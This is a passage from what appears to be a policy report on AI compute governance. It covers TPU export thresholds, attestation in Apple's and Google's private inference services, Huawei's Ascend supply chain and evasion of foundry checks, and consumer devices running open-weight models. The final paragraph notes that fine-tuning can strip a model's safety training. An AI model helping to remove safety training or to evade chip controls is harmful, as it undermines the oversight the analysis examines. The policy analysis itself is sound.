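The 8i has about a fifth less arithmetic throughput than the 8t, but a third more HBM and three times the SRAM, which Google sized for the key-value caches of reasoning models. This suits decode, but the two chips differ far less than a GPU and Nvidia's LPU do. Vahdat writes that both can run various workloads, and Google's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as inference. In November Google added the TPU 8tx, a confidential-inference system based on the training chip. The 8i is not the inference-only kind of chip that Scher and Thiergart wanted. A regulator who exempted chips sold for inference would exempt some that can also train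 models.

The export rules don't depend on such labels. The 8t has a TPP of 50,400 (12,600 × 4), more than three times that of the H100, and the 8i has a TPP of at least 40,000. Both are far above the ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 policy on sales to China.

### How computing capacity divides among designers

Other large GPU buyers have followed Google in developing their own AI chips. Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia, Microsoft has Maia, Meta has MTIA, and OpenAI has been designing a chip with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) rates Google's programme the most mature among the large cloud companies.

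The best public estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, puts the total capacity of AI chips sold or delivered in recent years at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia designed over 60% of that capacity, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (January 2026). If Nvidia's share were exactly 60%, other companies' chips would equal about 6 million H100s. The GPU share looks larger by revenue, at roughly 80%, partly because Google does not pay itself the markup that Nvidia charges.

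Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from reported revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia and AMD have sold. For example, a company that earned $30 billion from chips with an average price of $30,000 must have sold about a million. The method works poorly for companies that make chips for themselves, because they have no sales to report. Epoch AI therefore has most confidence in its Nvidia figures and least in those for Amazon's Trainium. Known data centres establish a minimum number of Trainium chips, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence.

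Epoch AI separately estimated that Google also owned more computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The largest owner's chips therefore leave the fewest commercial records. CNAS wanted a record of who owns each chip, which a seller could compile from its invoices. For TPUs in Google's own buildings, a government would have to ask Google for this information or ask the foundry how many wafers it delivered.

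### How an iPhone checks a server

An online service can encrypt a request on its way to the server, but the server must decode it to run the model, as Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, explains. Users normally have to take the company's word for what happens next. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to replace some of that trust with attestation. When a request needs a larger model than the phone can run, the phone and the servers go through these steps:

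1. The phone receives the public keys of several servers, along with a signed report of the software that each server has loaded.
2. The phone compares the measurements in each report with a public log of Apple's software releases.
3. The phone encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key so that only servers whose software matches the log can recover it.
4. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

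According to Apple's description, reproduced in a forum post on the German technology site ComputerBase, the measurements cover all the code on the server. The log is append-only, so Apple can add a release but cannot remove or alter one unnoticed. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production release so that outsiders can examine the measured code. In a blog post that quotes this promise in full, the programmer Simon Willison called it the most impressive part of the design (Willison, 2024).

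Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* does not let engineers log in to a failing server, even during a severe outage, because the attestation would be worthless if an engineer could bypass the privacy protections. Staff also cannot load extra software onto a running server to get around this rule. Many other cloud services let senior engineers log in to inspect a failing server.

The phone can enforce the check because it can withhold data that the server needs. If Apple put unlisted software on a server, iPhones would send it nothing that it could read. A regulator who requests a report from an H100 has nothing comparable to withhold.

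### Google's version on specialised chips

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It lets devices such as Pixel phones use Gemini models that run on TPUs. The servers that receive and route requests have AMD processors with an ordinary trusted execution environment. TPUs did not have one, so Google hardened the machines that host them. Nobody can log in to these machines to run commands, and they run only software that has passed attestation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the protection as comparable to that of a typical trusted execution environment.

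Attestation in this system starts from Google's own root of trust, Titan, a separate security chip on the server's motherboard. Google installs Titan's keys at the factory. The checks run from the first changeable code up to the operating system.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Borg Prime, which schedules all the work in Google's network, checks each server's attestation and gives the server a signed token that expires. Servers present their tokens to each other before they exchange data. This resembles the linked attestation that Nvidia's LPX racks would need, and it already works across ordinary processors and TPUs. Google could build it without waiting for anyone else because it controls the TPUs, the servers' software, the network and the scheduler.

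A Pixel phone checks less for itself than an iPhone does. Its software contains a public key, and another internal Google system holds the matching private key. That system will decrypt a request only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime. The phone therefore relies on Google's systems to approve the server, while an iPhone itself compares the server's measurements with the log. Google publishes hashes of its server software in a public ledger before the software handles any requests, but it postponed outside inspection of the attestation evidence to releases after launch.

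Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They found several flaws, including one in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. An attacker might in some conditions work out who had sent a request by timing the traffic, though NCC rated this flaw hard to exploit. Overall, NCC concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

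### What a regulator would still not know

Both services are designed to assure users that their data is safe. A regulator would want to know which model is running, for whom, and at what scale, but much of the design makes this harder to find out. Google's relays hide where requests come from, the servers delete their data, and even the companies' own staff cannot look inside. Neither service's log shows how many servers there are or how many tokens they produce. Even an approved release can help someone write malware.

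A regulator could use the same structure for its own checks, though. Google's service already passes each answer through what it calls AI Safety Modules, which run in protected servers and filter the text for policy violations and copyrighted material. Google also describes a way to add up usage data inside a protected environment and release only anonymous totals. A government could require a small program in that environment to count the tokens each model produces and publish a daily total. A token count is normally easy to falsify because the owner controls the counting software, but attestation would show that the approved counter was running. The regulator would not need to see any prompts.

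Such a counter would cover only requests that go through the private service. Google could run any number of other TPUs outside the service, including the ones that train Gemini. Phones send data only to approved servers, but that doesn't restrict training runs, which don't need data from phones.

### A company that vouches for itself

The systems differ in how many companies would have to cooperate in order to cheat:

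| System | Who vouches for the hardware | Who runs it | Who relies on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in a rented data centre | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD | A cloud company | The customer |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | The iPhone's owner |
| Private AI Compute | Google, and AMD for some servers | Google | The phone's owner |
| TPU 8tx in a customer's building | Google and AMD | The customer | The owner of the model or the data |

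A cloud company that rents out H100s can't forge Nvidia's signature, and Nvidia has little to gain by helping it cheat. Apple and Google would need no accomplice, because they control both the signing and the servers. Anderson and colleagues describe how Borg Prime could issue a fraudulent token to an altered Google server, which would then send a copy of each user's data elsewhere. Different procedures protect each important component, so one dishonest employee could not do this alone. This protects users well against a rogue administrator, but it does much less for a treaty inspector, whose main concern is that the company, or the government behind it, has decided to hide something.

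Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power over its own system unavoidable. The hardware that runs the model needs access to the unencrypted data, so its designer could always add a hidden way to leak it. Fully homomorphic encryption would let a chip compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but the fastest known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI. Splitting each request among several independent companies, so that none of them could read it alone, is also impractical for now.

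Open designs for the root of trust could reduce how much outsiders must take on faith. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019 with the British non-profit lowRISC and other partners, is a public design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together, is a public design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into a larger processor, such as a GPU or an AI accelerator. Anyone can search these designs for mistakes and backdoors. If many manufacturers used Caliptra, a regulator could check their chips in much the same way, which would help because there are now so many kinds of chips.

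But an open design doesn't show that the chip in a particular server matches it. Confirming that means taking sample chips apart under a microscope, which destroys them. Google would still decide which software its servers accept as genuine, and a root of trust that works correctly will report that an approved program is running even if that program does something harmful.

Public logs deal with part of that problem by leaving permanent evidence. If Apple released software that copied users' data, it would have to list the release before iPhones would accept it, and a researcher might find the copying code months later. But someone has to inspect the software, and they can't do that from a hash alone, so Apple's promise to publish the software matters as much as the log. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to phones and another to researchers. Independent organisations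 can catch this if they keep their own copies and compare them, but they cannot use the log to find servers that never take part in the service.

Outside inspection can go further, but the companies currently set most of the terms. Apple gives researchers software to simulate one of its servers on a Mac, and it offers up to $1 million to anyone who can remotely run their own code on the real servers, as 9to5Mac reported. Apple (2025) also published a report on the controls over the system that prepares its servers for use. Google paid for NCC's review, which excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps, and some of the software has surely changed since. A government inspector would need the power to choose what to examine and when to visit.

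All of these remedies leave the final decision with the company. The FlexHEG proposal would take it away by requiring a quorum of outside parties to sign each change to the rules. If that requirement covered all the software on Google's servers, Google would need outside parties to sign off before it could fix a security hole.

### When TPUs leave Google's buildings

Location checks protect against buyers who resell chips or move them to another country. When Google keeps a TPU, there is no buyer, and the Google technicians who maintain the chip know where it is. The Chip Security Act would probably still apply when Google ships TPUs to its data centres abroad, but officials would learn little from the check that Google could not tell them.

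A Chinese company can rent these TPUs without moving any chips. The concern is then who the customer is and what they are doing, which falls under the oversight of cloud companies. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its limit at 12 million TPP, which 239 TPU 8t chips would exceed. That is about 2.5% of a full pod, so a customer could exceed the limit while using an inconspicuous share of a data centre.

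Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Google did not name the customers. Tom's Hardware reported in October that Meta is using TPUs to serve AI in production, in *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle's cloud is due to offer TPUs in 2027, according to Hale (2026) in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. By November, nearly 100 customers were renting or buying TPUs, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

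Once a TPU is in somebody else's building, it could be diverted, so a location check becomes useful again. An H100's signing key moves with the chip, whereas Google's documentation shows Titan, the root of trust, next to the main chip on the motherboard. If only Titan signed the replies to the location check, a smuggler could in principle leave the motherboards in Malaysia and move the TPUs onto new ones. To prevent this, each TPU would need its own key, or some other link to its Titan chip that breaks when the two are separated.

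Smuggling TPUs would probably be harder than smuggling GPUs in other ways. Google has few TPU customers, and they are large, well-known companies. A thief would also need compatible racks and people who know how to run TPUs. Software is becoming less of an obstacle, since Google now supports PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, and two popular open-source inference programs. Even a small theft could be valuable, because four TPU 8i chips have enough HBM to hold a trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter.

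The change also weakens Google's case that its service is private. Google lists the physical security of its data centres among the protections in Private AI Compute, but a customer controls physical access to its own building. Google's TPU 8tx is meant for customers who need confidentiality. Its AMD host processors check each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it reach protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Data stays encrypted in the host's memory and on its way to the TPU, and hardware isolates it while the TPU is working. TechRadar notes that Google has not published important security details, and in mid-November Google's product page still marked the system "Coming soon". Researchers with physical access have defeated this kind of protection on other server processors, so it is hard to say how well the 8tx would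 resist an owner determined to break it.

The 8tx gives model developers a commercial reason to check what is running on a customer's hardware. A developer that places a valuable model on a customer's machine wants proof that the customer cannot copy the weights, and can withhold the decryption key until the machine provides that proof. The developer is in much the same position as a regulator checking a distant data centre, except that the developer has a key to withhold. Its records could identify the chips and the approved software, and also the exact model if the software hashed the weights as they loaded. A government could require the developer to hand over copies of those records.

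## Huawei's Ascend: AI chips made beyond the reach of US rules

The US government can give orders to Nvidia, Google and Apple, and it can pressure the governments of the places where TSMC and Samsung make chips. It has no such power over Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend AI chips. Huawei sells most Ascends in China, and Chinese factories make a growing share of each chip. If these chips became good and plentiful enough, a mechanism in every Nvidia GPU would cover only part of the world's AI hardware.

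### Five steps in making a chip

A company designs the chip. A foundry then prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the pattern using light. Other factories make the HBM, and a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor.

| Step | Main companies outside China | Main Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (over 60% of AI computing capacity), Google and Amazon (most of the rest) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren |
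| Lithography machines | ASML (every machine of the most advanced type) | None at that level |
| Foundry | TSMC (most advanced AI chips), Samsung, Intel | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (97% of wafers together) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

The figure for HBM comes from AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls. Lithography is even more concentrated, as only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light. China cannot buy them, but Dutch and Japanese firms are still allowed to sell it some older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading foundry, prints finer patterns with such machines by printing a layer in several passes, which slows production and causes more defects. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors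 per square millimetre, about half the density that TSMC offers Nvidia. It expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

A government that wants a mechanism in every chip has to choose which step of production to regulate. Design is the natural choice because only the designer can build in a root of trust or licence blocks, but Washington cannot instruct Huawei's designers. A foundry can refuse to print a chip that lacks the mechanism. ASML's machines print whatever pattern the foundry loads, so ASML can't enforce the requirement. At that step, governments can only withhold the machines or their servicing, or attach conditions to them.

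A lock could also be built into HBM, in the small logic die that sits under each stack of memory and connects it to the processor. The lock could stop the memory from working with an unapproved chip. This would have affected Huawei, which has used a great deal of Samsung's HBM, but it would not affect memory from CXMT. Packaging is the weakest place to impose a requirement, because Chinese firms are strong in it and have decades of experience.

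In 2024, Huawei got past the checks of the foundry TSMC by buying roughly $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, that would have paid for 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies, or pieces of silicon, of the size in Huawei's 910C chip. That makes about 4 million dies before defects, enough for 2 million 910Cs at two dies each. A rule based on the customer's identity fails when the customer lies about it. A rule that every large AI die must contain an approved root of trust might have worked better here, because TSMC could have checked the design files regardless of who sent them.

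### The current Ascend chips

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in one version for prefill and another for decode. Both use the same two processor dies, which perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. Each die is about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because SMIC now makes most of them, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

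The difference between the versions is the memory:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory | Speed of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB of stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 3,200 GB/s |
| Ascend 950PR (prefill) | 750,000 | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1,600 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (decode) | 320,000 | 96 or 144 GB of HBM, mostly Chinese | 4,000 GB/s |

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, the cheap low-power memory used in phones. This is partly because the memory is too far from the processor for HBM in a picture that reportedly shows the chip. At the start of 2026, CXMT was already making plenty of LPDDR but could make very little HBM.

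Slow memory affects prefill least. With the 70-billion-parameter model at eight bits, either version of the 950 could process at most about 7,100 prompt tokens a second, half as many as an H200. In decode for a single user, the 950PR could produce 23 tokens a second, the 950DT 57 and the H200 69. On paper, the 950DT therefore reaches more than four-fifths of the H200's decode speed with half its arithmetic speed. Huawei also sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which it claims has 2.87 times the H20's performance with 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* points out that nobody can verify this, since the H20 doesn't support that format. The H20 is faster in decode, because its memory is 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR's.

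Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million GPUs. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's total. The mix of Ascend models is uncertain, and the allowance for smuggled memory is based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenues. But the estimated number of Ascends matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

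Huawei's output is a small share of Nvidia's, but the chips it makes in 2026 alone could hold about 6.5 million AI agents. This estimate uses the same method that gave up to 2.7 million agents for the smuggled chips. A 910C or 950PR has room for five agents, and a 96-gigabyte 950DT has room for two. With five agents on a 950PR, each would produce only about 13 tokens a second. No American meter, licence or location check would apply to any of these chips.

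### Which bottlenecks matter less for inference

Export controls on chip-making were meant to limit arithmetic performance, and they have. Decode depends more on memory speed, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia. The combined memory speed of every Ascend in the table is between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total for 2026, compared with less than 4% for arithmetic. Price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar.

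Huawei can also compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, and a planned successor would link 8,192. In a mixture-of-experts model, each chip can then hold just a few experts and read them quickly. The chips must constantly exchange messages, but Huawei reports that 96% of these are only two bytes long, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how many messages the chips can send per second. Nobody outside Huawei has the measurements needed to judge how well the largest systems work.

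A chip that kept its weights in SRAM, like the Groq 3 LPU, would need no HBM. It would not need the newest factories either, because SRAM cells have shrunk much less than other circuits in recent generations. One bit of SRAM takes up about 0.027 square micrometres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 0.021 on its 3-nanometre process. The LPU's 500 megabytes would take up about 108 square millimetres at 7 nanometres, plus wiring and control circuits, which is well within what SMIC can print. Groq's first chip used an even older 14-nanometre process.

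Holding a model in SRAM takes many more dies. A 70-billion-parameter model at eight bits fills 140 LPUs but fits on one Ascend 950DT, which has two processor dies. Huawei's 2026 output of 950PRs contains 1.5 million dies and can hold 750,000 copies of the model. If Huawei used those dies for SRAM chips with the LPU's capacity, they could hold only about 10,700. Huawei would then be short of foundry capacity instead of memory, so SRAM would make sense only for customers who pay a lot for speed.

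HBM therefore remains the main bottleneck for fast, affordable decode. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascends that year. In February, AI Frontiers had guessed that China could make enough for about 600,000 H100-class chips across all its chip designers, but called its figures highly uncertain. CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to keep expanding through 2026 or 2027, but may struggle after that.

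Software is the other weakness. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends but could not complete the run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Inference is simpler because the work is repetitive and a fault in one chip need not ruin weeks of progress, but poor software can still waste much of a chip's speed. Demand is strong despite this. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes Huawei's "candid admission" that supply cannot keep up.

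### The H20 dispute

China objected to built-in controls before any law required them. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use "controllable" Chinese chips. Two days later the White House published an AI plan that called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of its H20 chip and hand over documents.

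The regulator gave two reasons, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither is evidence that the H20 contained such a feature. The summons was a mild step that could lead to a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal security review would have been far more serious. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

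Nvidia denied the accusation on the same day. A spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). David Reber's statement against kill switches followed a few days later in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. To show what a remote shutdown could disrupt, Reber lists places where Nvidia's GPUs work, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia prefers software features that users control, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* explains. Its later location software fits that description for customers who choose to install it, but less well for the foreign neoclouds that must now use it.

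Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The limits continued after Washington approved the better H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those 600,000 chips have about two-thirds of the arithmetic capacity of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

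### Do controls drive buyers away?

Opponents of mandatory controls argue that these controls would help companies like Huawei. Given two similar chips, a data centre in Malaysia would prefer the one that no foreign government can track or switch off. Each sale Nvidia lost would bring its rival money and engineers who find faults in the rival's software, which would make the next sale easier. Over time, a smaller share of the world's chips would have the controls. Chinese experts made a version of this argument during the H20 dispute. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports their view that a proven backdoor would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's business worldwide.

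There is some evidence for this, but it mostly concerns bans. AsiaOne credits US export controls with helping Huawei become a prominent supplier. Epoch AI describes how the controls push Chinese developers to use Ascends, and how their complaints can then help improve the software. Under a location check, unlike a ban, customers can still buy the better chip. A November 2026 US rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). That gives buyers there a stronger reason to look elsewhere than a location check would.

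Supporters of controls reply that China is moving away from US chips anyway. The H200s in Hong Kong are good evidence for this, since no law required them to have a tracking feature and Beijing still kept most of them out. AsiaOne reports that Beijing did so to depend less on US technology. Fear of hidden controls may be part of the reason for that goal, but removing the Chip Security Act from the defence bill would hardly end it.

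The other reply is that most buyers can't switch yet because Huawei makes too few chips. If the buyers of a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output wanted to switch, they would need the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, over two and a half times what Huawei will produce. Huawei can't even meet demand in China. This reply is strong for the next few years, but the gap between Huawei's supply and potential demand may narrow. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but it would be enough to supply some foreign customers.

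A location check should deter buyers less than a kill switch, but only if they believe the chip doesn't contain both. The Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, as though one implied the other, and foreign buyers who cannot inspect the firmware have some reason to make the same assumption. The Act's ban on mandatory kill switches therefore helps only if buyers believe the chips have none.

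### Chinese controls on Chinese chips

China could require its own mechanisms more easily than the United States could. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production of AI computing capacity, and Huawei relies heavily on one foundry and one large maker of HBM. The assumption that a government can reach the few firms that matter therefore holds for the Chinese government too. The mechanisms would also take up little of the chip. At SMIC's density, the two dies of an Ascend 950 have room for about 90 billion transistors, and 10,000 of Petrie's licence blocks would use 0.4% of them.

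The Chinese government might want such a system to keep track of who in China runs powerful models. It would do little to reassure the US government, because the Chinese government would hold the keys and could sign false reports. The same problem arises when Google vouches for its own TPUs, but American regulators can't inspect the Chinese government as they could Google.

A treaty would need a mechanism that neither side could secretly control, which FlexHEG aimed to provide. Both countries could build the same public root-of-trust design into their chips, and each could take apart samples of the other's. Ansari argues that such hardware should meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible. This standard is considerably easier to meet, and it would also let China keep making its own chips.

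Beijing objected to American control over the H20, which is little evidence of whether China would accept a shared control. But Chinese inspectors would want the same access to Nvidia's designs as American inspectors had to Huawei's, and both companies would fear for their trade secrets. A simpler approach would be to estimate how many AI chips a country could have made by counting HBM stacks. Half of Huawei's 2026 output probably contains no HBM, so that count would miss much of Huawei's prefill capacity.

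The United States could offer chip-making machines or HBM in exchange for Chinese cooperation. AI Frontiers instead recommends tighter controls, including pressure on the Netherlands to ban the servicing of ASML machines already in China. Tighter controls would slow Huawei down but leave the United States with less to offer, because it can attach conditions only to sales it is willing to allow.

### How long the concentration may last

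On the CNAS timetable, if development began in January 2027, it would end between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The new chips would not be widespread before mid-2032, and Ansari warns that chip-making may no longer be concentrated enough by then.

Forecasts of Chinese production suggest that the concentration will outlast the development stage. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei hopes to catch up mainly by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, which would let older machines match the density of a newer process. It is trying this first with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Both dates fall before the new mechanisms would be widespread.

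The concentration of chip supply may end sooner for inference than for training. Counting only Ascends with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that from 2026 to 2028 Nvidia's lead will fall from nearly 200-fold to 100-fold in total arithmetic and from 71-fold to 32-fold in total memory speed. If both leads kept shrinking at their current rates, Nvidia would still ship about 12 times as much arithmetic as Huawei in 2034, but only about three times as much memory speed. This projection is uncertain because it stretches a two-year trend over eight years, and Nvidia may pull further ahead. But a plan that relies on American control of supply has less time if it targets inference.

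## Phones, laptops and desktop computers that run capable models

A mechanism in every American and Chinese data-centre chip would not cover the models that people run on their own devices. In late 2026, a gaming PC or a good laptop can run open-weight models about as capable as the world's best models of about a year earlier, and a phone can run smaller ones. Most of these devices already have a root of trust, but nobody designed it to report what the owner computes.

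### What fits in memory, and how fast it runs

A device can run a model comfortably if the weights fit in its memory:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At four bits each, 30 billion parameters take 15 gigabytes. In practice a model needs somewhat more memory, because the key-value cache also takes up space and some weights stay at higher precision. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B would take 15.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, but it needs about 20, according to the website Intelligibberish (2026). That fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

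A personal device usually serves one person, so memory sets the limit on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip can read 273 gigabytes a second from memory. To run a dense model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, it has to read all 15 gigabytes for each token, so it can produce at most 18 tokens a second, about three times as fast as most people read. For a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses 3 billion parameters per token, it reads only 1.5 gigabytes per token, and the limit rises to about 180 tokens a second.

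| Device | Memory | Memory speed | Dense model, tokens per second | Mixture of experts, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB | about 80 GB/s | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Pro) | up to 48 GB | 273 GB/s | 18 | 180 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming card (2020) | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 62 | 620 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card (2025) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 | 1,190 |
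| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 320 | 3,200 |

Mixture-of-experts models suit personal computers because they need a lot of memory but don't need it to be very fast, and ordinary memory is much cheaper than high-bandwidth memory.

Real speeds are lower than the theoretical limit. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports about 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s for a model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If the weights were stored at four bits, that is a third of the limit for one card. Software accounts for part of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes slow speeds to "severe software and inference engine bottlenecks". Better software could therefore speed up machines that people already own.

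### How far behind the frontier

New models for this hardware appear every few weeks. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, and *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026) presents it as a model for hobbyists. Its name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token, so its weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, according to Intelligibberish.

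Phones run smaller models. According to Intelligibberish, Gemma 4 E2B needs about 1.5 gigabytes and can produce more than 60 tokens a second on small devices. The larger E4B matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, on a set of short programming problems. This suggests that models on phones are about two years behind the leading models, though the test is fairly easy.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that open-weight models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, reached the same benchmark scores as the best models of any size 6 to 12 months later. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI warns that the delay in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for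 particular benchmarks.

Inkling 2 Mini, the model in Botmonster Tech's speed figure, is an example of this problem. The model, from the American company Thinking Machines, beats Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But it ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code without editing any files.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, had no newer estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026. More recent studies cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are too big for a gaming card. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. A personal device cannot do better than the best open-weight model,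 so it trails the best closed models by at least as long. If the range of 6 to 12 months still holds, a gaming card can now match the best models from some point between December 2025 and June 2026.

Personal computers can run increasingly capable models even if their hardware does not improve. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on a capabilities index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026).

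The prices of AI services have also fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Only the better algorithms help someone who already owns a laptop, so these figures overstate how fast the models that laptop can run are improving.

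### Which dangers need a data centre

One person with a personal computer and a model can do many harmful things, such as write convincing scam messages or get help with malware. They can also remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. In *QLoRA* (2023), Tim Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

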